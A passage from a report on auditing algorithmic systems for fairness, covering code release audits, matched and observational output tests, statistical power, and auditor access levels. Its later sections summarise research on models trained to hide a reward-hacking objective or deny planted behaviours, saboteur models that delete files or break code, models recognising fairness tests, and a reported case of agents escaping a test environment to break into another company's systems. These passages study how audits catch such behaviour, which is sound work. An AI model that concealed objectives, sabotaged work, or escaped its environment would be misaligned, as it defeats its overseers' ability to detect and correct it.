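| March 2023 | Missing | Published separately from the code |
| September 2025 | Missing | Placeholders, all 0.0 |
| January 2026 | Missing | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Small demonstration version | Formula without values |
| August 2026 | Training code, but reportedly not the live weights | Published |

Narayanan noted that without the 2023 models, nobody could find out why Twitter had recommended a post to a particular user. Twitter couldn't release the models, or the data behind them, without violating users' privacy. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave the posts two to four times the audience, because a score affects reach only through a complicated feedback loop with users. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source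 algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that early reports that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine were based on a misreading of the code.

The September 2025 release had about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the components and data that produced it. They recorded 13 dead ends, where live code depends on something that X left out, such as the ranking models or the real values of the 30 coefficients. For example, they traced the score of a reply shown to someone who doesn't follow its author. The code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reply comes from outside the viewer's network and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score. But X can override these default values, and the original score comes from a model outside the release.

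Bekavac and Mayer also checked whether the current product could still run each piece of code. X had left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, so a reader could easily have reported rules that no longer applied. For instance, the explicit boosts for subscribers had been removed or remained only in unused code. Subscriber status had become an input to the ranking model, which could raise or lower a post's score by an amount the release doesn't show. The subscribers' advantage may have disappeared, or it may now be in model weights that X hasn't published.

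Code review can support a company's denial as well as an accusation. Grok, X's language model, can label a post's politics as left, right or neutral, and a programmer wrote in a comment in the code that the label doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the released code that used the label. They also found that the system can log how many posts with each label a viewer received, although this is off by default. They couldn't tell what unreleased services might do with the log.

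In January 2026, X published a rewritten system that ranks posts with a model based on Grok. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that auditing it from the release was "not really possible at all" (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). There is much less to find by reading the code, because X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most other handwritten rules, according to the notes to its May release (X, 2026).

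The August release was far more substantial. It included the code that trains the ranking model, synthetic data to try it on and the working coefficients. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the coefficients: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

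X explained the next day that the coefficients multiply predicted probabilities and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. It added this correction after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

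Readers can also use the coefficients to calculate how users' prejudice could affect a feed. Suppose the model predicts that a viewer is equally likely to like posts by two groups of people, but has a 0.02% chance of reporting one group's posts and a 0.01% chance of reporting the other's. The higher chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023, and its predicted chance of a like would have to rise by 4.7 percentage points to make up for that. X says that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, which would limit the damage. Whether the live model predicts more reports for any group depends on its weights. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, reports that X left out these weights and blanked out several of the cut-offs for how severe a violation must be.

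### Showing that the reviewed code is the code in use

A public repository doesn't prove that the company runs the same software. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that X's live system matches its published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers can do much of this check with established techniques.

One way to check that published source code matches the program a company runs is a *reproducible build*. Programmers write source code, and other software translates it into the file that a computer runs. Two translations of the same source often differ slightly because they include details such as the time and the folder names. If the developer removes these differences, outsiders can build exactly the same file and compare its hash, a short fingerprint, with that of the company's file. X's older repository didn't allow this for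 the whole system. X noted in the repository's description that it had left out the top-level build file.

Even if the files match, the servers could be running something else. Some processors can hash the software they load and sign the hash with a key that the operator can't extract, a technique called *remote attestation*. The hashes would have to cover the model weights and configuration as well as the program, since X could produce a very different feed from the same code by changing its coefficients.

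Signed records of individual decisions can add evidence. For each decision, the system would store the inputs, the output and the hashes of everything it used, in a log that the company can't rewrite without detection. An auditor would then rerun a random sample. If different software had produced 1% of the decisions, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the auditor would notice only if the rerun gave a different result. Language models complicate this check because a model such as Grok may label the same post differently on a second run. Bekavac and Mayer therefore want auditors to have the stored labels as well as the prompts.

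### AI models as code reviewers

Few auditors have time to read 615,000 lines of code, so AI models can help. Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude to find definitions and trace references between files, and they verified every claim about the code themselves. They did not measure how often Claude missed something.

Most tests of AI code reviewers concern security flaws and ordinary bugs. No tests published in 2025 or 2026 appear to cover errors that affect fairness, and good results on security may not carry over. Many security flaws break rules that apply to almost any program, such as never trusting what a user types, but code that fills in missing occupations with the most common one breaks no such rule. A reviewer would object to it only after learning that some blanks mean the question didn't apply. Likewise, the function in the DNA tool was suspicious mainly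 because the laboratory had described a different method.

A useful test would plant faults like these in realistic pipelines, give the AI reviewer the data documentation and the stated method, and count the faults it missed and its false alarms. Without such results, an auditor can reasonably use an AI model to find the relevant lines, but shouldn't conclude that the code is fair because the model reported no faults.

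## Testing the outputs

An output test shows what people receive from a system, whatever combination of data, target, code and business rules produced it. In a *matched test*, the auditor submits inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. In an *observational test*, the auditor collects decisions about real people and compares the groups.

### Matched applications

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with matched pairs of fictional job applicants. They wrote four pairs for each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each applicant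 a phone interview.

Only the pairs that get two different answers carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers to 1,396 pairs. It chose the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is a gap of 2.1 percentage points over all the pairs. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should divide roughly evenly. McNemar's test checks this by computing (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the two counts. The result here is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

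The applicants in a matched pair differ only in the signal being tested, so a difference in the decisions is direct evidence that the signal changed the outcome. Matched tests also suit small groups, because the auditor can invent as many applicants as the test requires. But a matched test would not have detected the problem with the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost, because race was not an input.

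The test also assumes that the signal stands for the group, which is a strong assumption when the signal is only a first name. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement, and measured how each signal shifted a model's answers. The shifts for Black and White users were nearly identical when both groups were signalled in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.98, but shifts for the same group under different kinds of signal had a correlation of only 0.66. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users under some signals and White users under others. An auditor who tries only one signal could therefore report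 either result.

When an audit signals gender with more than a name and pronouns, its results can be harder to interpret. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. The male version of a résumé might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager". All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8%. In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the name and pronouns separately from the phrases. The phrases raised the male estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, but the name and pronouns did so in only four. Whether the effect of the phrases counts as gender bias depends on how men and women actually describe themselves, and nobody had checked these phrases with human readers.

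### When a matched test finds nothing

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. To find out how much they could have missed, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a large planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. Every audit that reports no bias should include a check like this.

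Their study also shows how the test itself can affect the result. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings. When the models ranked identical applications side by side, they tied every one. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties can't show whether race affects the rankings. The researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality to get informative rankings.

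Names were the only signal in that study. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) instead used anonymised résumés with subtle social and cultural details. Eighteen models ranked the eight groups in broadly similar orders. Their agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement. Removing names from applications may therefore leave enough information for a model to treat groups differently.

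### Comparing real decisions

Observational tests use real applicants instead of invented ones, but these applicants differ in many ways besides their group. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes two common approaches and how each can fail.

A *benchmark test* compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, usually after adjusting for relevant differences such as income. If the auditor leaves out a relevant difference, the remaining gap may not be discrimination. Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If an auditor of Earnest, the student lender, had compared only applicants whose colleges had the same default rate, the audit would have missed the effect of Earnest's use of that rate. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes comparing people of similar estimated risk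 instead. This avoids adjusting for too much, but it only partly fixes the problem of omitted differences, because the risk estimate can still lack important facts.

An *outcome test* compares how decisions turn out for different groups. If approved Black borrowers repay more often than approved White borrowers, the lender may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. But repayment rates can differ even when the lender applies the same standard to both groups. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, compared with 64% in the other, because the first group has more applicants far above the cut-off.

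Gaebler and Goel prove that the two tests are much more reliable together. If group B is generally less likely to repay, a single cut-off for everyone would give B fewer approvals and a lower repayment rate. Fewer approvals would then prove nothing, but a higher repayment rate would point to a stricter cut-off for B. If B is generally more likely to repay, a single cut-off would give B more approvals and a higher repayment rate, so only fewer approvals would point to a stricter cut-off. So if B has both fewer approvals and a higher repayment rate, the lender is holding B to a higher standard in either case.

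The lender from the first section approved 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and 96% of A's borrowers repaid, compared with 91% of B's. The benchmark test suggests bias against B, but the outcome test suggests leniency towards B. Because the two tests conflict, together they don't establish discrimination. When Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

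The proof assumes that as the estimated chance of repayment rises, the proportion of applicants who belong to B either only rises or only falls. This assumption can fail when the lender has much better information about one group than the other, a known problem with credit records. It held approximately in data from an online lender, and in the education and criminal justice data that Gaebler and Goel checked.

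### How many people a test needs

Even a fair system produces some gap by chance. An auditor usually accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that isn't real, and wants an 80% chance, called the test's *power*, of detecting one that is. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell 50% from 35%, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.4775/0.0225, or about 170 people per group. Telling 50% from 45% takes 7.85 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560 per group. Detecting a gap one-third as large takes roughly nine times as many people because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

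Testing with matched pairs takes far fewer applicants than comparing separate groups, because the two applicants in a pair share everything except the signal. The number of pairs needed is about 7.85 × *d*/*g*², where *d* is the share of pairs that get different answers and *g* is the gap in selection rates. If 6% of pairs get different answers, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs. Detecting the same gap between separate groups with selection rates near 50% takes about 9,800 people in each group. Pairs built around the same job advertisement are not fully independent, so a real test needs somewhat more pairs than the formula gives.

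The four-fifths rule does not account for chance. If a system selects five of ten people in one group and three of ten in another, the ratio is 0.60, well below the rule's 0.80 threshold, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Small and intersecting groups

Adding people to the larger group doesn't help much when the other group is small. With 100 people in the small group, a test has 80% power only for gaps of about 14 points or more, even if the larger group is unlimited. With 30 people, the gap must be at least about 26 points.

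Combining characteristics shrinks the groups quickly. In a sample of 2,000 applicants, an ethnic group that makes up 5% has 100 people. If half are women and a fifth of the women are over 50, only ten are women over 50. Such combinations matter because a system can be fair on average to women and to older people but still treat older women badly.

When a group is very small, even the rejection of every member may not be statistically significant. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16, which is above the 5% significance threshold. If it rejects 80% of applicants, it would have to reject 14 members in a row to reach significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out this boundary for each group size, so an auditor can learn in advance which groups are too small to test.

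Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations. If the auditor tests each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, a perfectly fair system has a 71% chance of failing at least one. A simple correction divides the 5% by 24, but then each test needs about twice as many people.

One early response was to relax the requirement for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a rule by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing it with a limit. If the limit is one percentage point, a group that makes up 20% of the population can differ from the average by up to five points, but a group that makes up 1% can differ by almost any amount. The rule makes the statistics manageable, but it removes most of the protection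 for the smallest groups.

A better approach is to report the uncertainty. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. A gap of 12 points with a margin of error of 9 scores 3, and the same gap with a margin of 14 scores zero. But a group that scores zero may still have been treated unfairly. With five people in a group and a selection rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 44 points, so a real gap of 15 points would usually score zero.

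### A hiring tool that passed in total

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford and two other universities published *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of a hiring algorithm's real decisions across many employers. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each position, a model compares an applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommends the applicant or doesn't. The model doesn't use names or photographs, so an auditor can't test it by changing them.

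The company had already tried to remove bias from each model, and its researchers had found no gap across all applications combined that was large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a selection ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having *adverse impact* on a group if the selection ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions.

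| | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 | 0.8% |

Adverse impact on Black applicants also varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group in the affected positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

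A hypothetical vendor with two jobs shows how pooling can hide a gap:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 56 of 200 (28%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs together | 216 of 400 (54%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.90 |

The finance gap is statistically significant and fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures pass. If 300 of the Black applicants had chosen the warehouse and 300 of the White applicants had chosen finance, with the same rates in each job, the combined figures would be 67% for Black applicants and 50% for White applicants, and the vendor would appear to favour Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately. They note that official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to let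 vendors merge data across employers.

Separate tests each include fewer people, so they miss more cases of adverse impact. The study included positions where as few as 30 people in a group had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants hadn't stated it. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the affected positions. They had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether the models' choices were justified. Adverse impact alone also doesn't make a practice illegal.

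Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, misstates two points. It gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact, but 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. It also says the tools "increase racial bias", which the study can't show without data on what human screeners would have decided about the same people.

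Among people who applied to four positions, the tool rejected 10% from all four, a harm that no single employer's audit could find. If rejections were independent, each with the average probability of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days, so someone who did badly in the games may face similar judgments from several employers.

### What a company can hide from an auditor

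A company that can recognise an auditor's queries could pass an output test by answering them with a fairer model than the one its customers get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an auditor can limit this manipulation by knowing something about the correct answers. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they are as accurate as they would be if the company were not manipulating the audit.

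The first result is that this knowledge must stay private. If the company knows which answers the auditor regards as plausible, and at least one plausible set of answers is fair, the company can supply that set and pass both checks. Public benchmark datasets therefore do not protect against a company determined to deceive the auditor.

If the auditor keeps a private set of labelled cases, the company has to guess. Its best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as it needs to close the gap. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the real model would approve 50% of one and 35% of the other. To equalise the rates, the company must change at least 150 of the 2,000 answers, or 7.5%. That many changes will probably stand out if honest models for this task are wrong 3 to 5% of the time. But if they are wrong 10 to 20% of the time, a company whose real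 model is wrong 10% of the time can make all 150 changes and still look honest.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of detection, which depends on the number of cases, the error rate the auditor tolerates and the gap between groups in the auditor's own labels. If there is no such gap, the chance is zero, because the altered answers fit the labels too well. In experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Adding test cases reduced the gap they could hide to zero for an easy task, recognising smiles, but not for the other three setups, even with 5,000 cases.

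The analysis deliberately assumes a bad case for the auditor, in which the company receives all the queries at once and knows they come from an auditor. Auditors can improve their chances by sending queries that look like ordinary use, or by comparing the company's answers with results collected from real users, as crowd-sourced tests do. The formula also assumes that the company's real model is accurate and that the auditor has reliable labels, which don't exist for refused loan applicants.

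### When an audit result expires

Even an honest audit result applies only to the model tested, and companies often replace their models. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points in 2023, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in 2026. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, although two of those results were not statistically significant after correction. An employer that relied on an audit of the 2023 model would now be wrong about both the direction and the size of the bias.

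The simplest response is to repeat the test after every update, which takes little effort if a matched test runs automatically. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way to approve some updates in advance. The company tells the auditor what kind of model it may switch to, such as a decision forest or a neural network. The auditor samples the current model's decisions, measures the gap in selection rates, and searches the proposed kind of model for versions with the same gap, within a chosen tolerance. The company can switch to any of these versions without changing the audited result.

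Ajarra and Basu prove that finding one suitable model takes no more information, in a technical sense, than learning to imitate the original model. For 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, their formula still gives 18/0.05² × ln(8 × 1,000/0.05), or about 86,000 decisions. That many is enough even in the worst case, and the method needed far fewer in trials. With 1,000 decisions, its estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 points on US criminal justice records and 0.8 points on student records.

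The method preserves any gap the first audit found, even an unfair one. It covers only differences in selection rates between broad groups, so an approved update could still change the error rates or treat an intersecting group worse. It also assumes that the applicant pool stays the same, which may not hold for a lender that enters a new market. Ajarra and Basu suggest it for language models, whose frequent updates make the problem most pressing, but they haven't tested it on one.

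### From a gap to its cause

Output tests rarely show why a gap exists. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know why the hiring tools were biased. The cause could be the employees an employer chose as examples, a game that favours one group for reasons unrelated to the job, or a cut-off that is poorly suited to some positions.

An output test can also miss unfairness that leaves selection rates equal. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine a company with a reputation for not hiring women, so that only unusually strong female candidates apply. The company makes sure it accepts men and women at equal rates, and a model trained on its decisions learns to require stronger qualifications from women. A test of selection rates would not detect this. The authors, two of whom work for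 an auditing firm, would look for it by comparing the training data with the population it came from.

Matched tests can narrow the search for a disparity's cause by changing one thing at a time, as Keita and colleagues did when they separated names from descriptive phrases. The Stanford researchers were able to do something similar on a larger scale because pymetrics agreed to run 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant with results would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. The test showed how much an applicant's chances depended on which jobs they chose, but it didn't show which games or which employees' results had produced the racial gaps.

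## What auditors find with and without the data

Few outside auditors get the cooperation that pymetrics gave the Stanford researchers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most third-party assessments of leading AI companies rely on publicly available information and products. A company that offers more access usually sets the terms in a private contract, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

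*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent case in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

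### Queries, internals and development records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. *Black-box access* lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *White-box access* lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activations and fine-tune it. *Grey-box access* covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability that a language model assigns to each word. *Outside-the-box access* covers records of how the developer built and used the system, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

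White-box access doesn't include those records. An auditor with every weight in a lender's model still can't see which past borrowers the lender left out of the training data or who decided what counted as a default.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries aren't enough. An auditor can't try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased. Developers can also tailor their answers to tests they know about, as the previous section described. Finally, a test that finds a fault offers little help in fixing it.

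Their example of what access to a model's internals adds concerns language models that flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to try examples and look for flattery. An auditor who can also see the activations can train a classifier to detect from them whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could run the same test for an applicant's race. Either result would still leave some doubt, because a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed, and a model can carry information about race without using it in its decisions.

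Development records help auditors decide what to test. If the records show that the developer relied on ratings from an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows which biases the model may have picked up. Auditors can also use the records to trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that the weights can stay on the company's servers while the auditor's programs run there. The auditor could first develop those programs on mock versions of the model and data. For full access, auditors could work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

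*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, which an audit of documents or published code can't guarantee, as the gaps in X's releases showed. Queries also work on any kind of model and carry less risk for the company. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have queries, so these arguments don't conflict with theirs. The two sides disagree mainly about how useful further access is, which a few experiments have tried to measure.

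### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the most direct test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted a fault in a language model and asked four teams of researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it.

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers. Anthropic's researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate or to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. Someone using the model might notice that it put chocolate in unsuitable recipes, but would have no obvious way to connect this with its tendency to recommend films.

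Three of the teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth could only query the model. About one document in 10,000 in the teams' data revealed the flaw. A team reading at random would have needed about 30,000 documents to be fairly sure of finding one, so searching for terms connected with the model's odd behavior made more sense.

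All three teams with the data identified the objective, after 1.5, 31 and 10 researcher-hours. The team with queries alone gave up after more than 70 hours, having identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours.

The difference is striking, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also differed in size and skill, as the spread from 1.5 to 31 hours suggests. And because three teams received both the weights and the data, the design can't separate their effects. However, one of the successful teams never used the weights, which suggests that the data alone can be enough.

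The data were unusually helpful, though, because some of the documents explicitly described the flaw. Real training data seldom include such descriptions. There were none in the hospital's cost records or in the lists of numbers used in the subliminal learning experiments.

A hidden objective is also a different kind of fault from unfairness. The planted objective had nothing to do with who the user was, and the model had been trained to conceal it. Most unfair models have not been trained to hide their unfairness, and an auditor can measure it by comparing groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training data can explain puzzling behaviour, but only indirect evidence that the data help auditors find unequal treatment.

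Anthropic's original model is not public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Simple black-box methods failed to reveal it. But inside the model, the researchers found a single feature that became active when the model recommended films, quoted needless decimals or showed any of several other planted habits. They didn't run a blind audit of the copy, so they couldn't say whether finding this feature would have led a team to the objective.

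### Repeating the experiment with AI auditors

People can't take the same test twice once they know the answer, and there are too few skilled auditors to run it hundreds of times. AI agents can start afresh on each attempt. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with Anthropic's original model, search its training data and examine its internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often stopped considering alternatives to its early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

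Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to the agent's success, which supports what the human teams found. However, the researchers developed the agent on the same test they used to measure it, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

A single planted fault can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour had four versions, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to deny it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

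The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most effective tools used a second model to write many varied inputs for the model under investigation, and the best of them raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training in denial.

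The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training to deny it. Anthropic's four teams had faced a model that was at least partly of the first type, which is another reason not to expect results like theirs everywhere.

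Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one particular tool, the agent never used it. Other tools produced so many false leads that the agent dropped lines of questioning that would have worked. In some cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. Examining its internals revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More capable agents would probably make better use of the same tools.

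One of the 14 behaviours resembles a fairness defect. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it used one of the tools that generate varied inputs. The tool had produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea to compare them with other users. A matched test would have found the difference immediately, but only if the auditor had thought to test for employer as well as race and sex.

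None of the tools in AuditBench searched the training data, so it doesn't show how much that data would help an auditor. It does show that an auditor who can only send queries may gain more from better queries than from access to the model's internals.

### Five models judged by their behaviour

Auditors can find a model's fault from its behaviour alone when the model does not hide it. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of an internal Anthropic model. They trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code, but did not train them to conceal it. They left the other two harmless. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

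The researcher identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three faulty models and below 50% for the two harmless ones. The agent's summaries and average scores flagged only one of the three faulty models.

The agent had nearly always marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but it lost them when it summarised thousands of results, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Similarly, pooling the pymetrics data had hidden the affected positions. Anyone running an automated audit should therefore read the worst individual cases as well as the averages.

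The task was easier than the one Marks and colleagues set. The researcher knew he was looking for sabotage and only had to answer yes or no for each model, while the four teams had to work out what the fault was. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the harmless models behaved worse than the versions Anthropic releases. If the saboteurs had been compared with a released model, the agent could have identified all three from its scores without human help.

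### Which access helps to measure a fairness gap

Goyal and colleagues measured how much different kinds of access improve a fairness audit. They trained 1,650 small classifiers whose average predictions for two groups differed by varying amounts. They then trained an auditor network to estimate this difference, the fairness gap, for each classifier. They varied the auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the classifier's internals it could see.

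Goyal and colleagues found that making more queries reduced the auditor's error the most. With a reasonably large auditing network, going from a few queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can calculate it without the internals.

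The results reversed in a second experiment, where a dishonest company answered some queries with the model's response to a different person. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance at telling honest answers from false ones (AUC of about 0.50), however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score as well raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers added roughly another 0.11. The private set of labelled cases described in the previous section also defends against this kind of cheating, and it doesn't require the company to open up its model.

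These were tiny models with five inputs, trained on artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a large commercial system. The "data" in the title refers to queries, and the auditor didn't get the classifiers' training data in any version of the experiment. No study in this section gave auditors an unfair model and varied whether they could see its training data. That experiment would answer the question most directly. It shouldn't be hard to run, since researchers can plant a biased label or leave out part of a group as easily as they can plant a hidden objective.

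### When the company edits the data it shares

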